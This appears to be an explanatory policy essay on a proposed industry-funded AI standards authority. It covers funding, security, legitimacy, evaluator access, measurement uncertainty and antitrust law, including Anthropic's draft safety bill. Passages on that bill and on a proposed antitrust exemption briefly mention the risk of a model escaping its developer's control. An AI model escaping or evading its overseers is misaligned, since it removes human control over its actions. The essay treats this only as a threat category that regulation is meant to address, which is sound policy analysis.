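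An AI body would depend on each funder far more than FINRA does. If three companies each paid a third of its costs, any one of them could remove a third of the budget by resigning, whereas losing a typical member would barely affect FINRA's budget. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that AI companies not fund the work of deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. They could instead fund shared testing tools, for example through the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. This would help, but the work of setting definitions would still need neutral funding, and CAISI's budget suggests that the government is not eager to provide it.

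An industry-run standards authority for AI would face a national security problem that FINRA has never had. FINRA might find fraud in a broker's records, but a test of a frontier model might reveal a new way to attack a power grid. Early access to every leading model would also make the authority an obvious target for foreign spies. It might leave dangerous abilities unexamined if it kept its distance from the intelligence agencies, but working too closely with them could make it an extension of them without their legal protections.

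Hassabis proposes that the body work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on these tests. A purely private authority would find this harder, because only the government can clear the authority's staff to see classified material. Its cyber threshold could differ from the NSA's, which it would not be allowed to see. For the government's own assessments, the Federation of American Scientists suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't rely on developers for money.

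An American body that American companies pay for will also struggle to be seen as legitimate. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept it as the judge of international standards. They also doubt that the public would trust a body that tests for the dangers companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Hassabis would let any organisation qualify as a "Frontier Lab" if its models met the benchmarks. This is fairer than membership by invitation, but a foreign developer would still be joining a body that its American rivals had designed.

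Other countries might follow the new authority's decisions anyway. Kahn points out that many national drug regulators rely heavily on the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. But the FDA has a long record and legal powers, and the new authority would start with neither. A foreign government building a model for its own military would have no reason to submit it to anyone.

Access is also a problem, because an evaluator can judge only what a company shows it. Companies now grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. Even the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work within limits the companies set. The Standards Authority could require access in a membership contract that a court would enforce. That would be stronger than a promise, but it wouldn't bind developers that didn't join.

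Industry money would help most with hiring. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for private companies, and a standards body with a large budget could afford them. Some would probably come from a developer and later return to one, so hiring them might also make the body less independent.

The last of the five problems is measurement. Models soon reach top scores on a benchmark, testers often leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate is weak evidence about a system that has changed since the test. Suppose a body sets a danger threshold at 60 percent on a test of 100 tasks. A model whose true success rate is 65 percent would still score below the threshold about one time in eight by chance. With 1,000 tasks, that would happen less than once in a thousand tests, but the test would cost more and take longer.

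Hassabis's frequent updates and secret tests would deal with some of this, and an industry body could probably revise a test faster than ISO or Congress. That is a good reason to let such a body write tests, but not to let it decide how much risk the public has to accept. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) similarly argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

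### Whether the rules would keep rivals out

Competitors suspect that the largest developers want safety rules that only they can afford to follow. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused them in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the companies seemed to be "asking for barriers to entry", which he called "moat digging".

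The White House Accord raises the same worry because it suggests that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". AI Central argues that if they became law, the signatories would have written rules they already met, while smaller companies and open-weight developers would have to build the same controls from scratch.

Fixed costs do favour large companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a developer that earned $20 billion, and 10 percent for one that earned $200 million. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would spare most small companies, but a growing one would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Whoever chose the benchmarks that define the frontier would therefore influence which companies had to pay. Cohere also has an interest here, since METR found no capability thresholds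 in Cohere's safety framework, and a standard that required them would mean new work for the company.

The companies reply that they want binding rules too. Lehane said that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, and OpenAI supported the federal framework that became the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department.

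Anthropic's bill answers part of the criticism, because a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would hardly write a law to regulate itself. It would also limit the government's power. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model could foreseeably cause a disaster in the near future. The disaster would have to kill or badly injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

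Cooperation between rivals can break competition law even if their motives are good. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Ten years later the Court refused to shield a maker of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, from antitrust liability. The company and other steel conduit makers had packed a meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a private electrical safety code that many governments wrote into law. They won the vote by 394 to 390.

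Sharing a test for dangerous abilities carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to release models. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with rivals on safety (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Amodei had written that companies would need a waiver to coordinate the pace of development, and he asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" their cooperation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests.

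Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow AI development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The consumers will have to show that the companies actually agreed, since rivals can lawfully reach the same opinion separately.

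Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Bloomberg's source said that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. As described, the exemption would not cover agreements to delay a model.

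Public supervision would give the companies more protection from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stockbrokers' fixed commissions, which would normally be illegal price-fixing, were immune because the SEC had the power to review them. By then the SEC had abolished them. A private AI authority that coordinated a slowdown without a public supervisor couldn't claim immunity on that ground.
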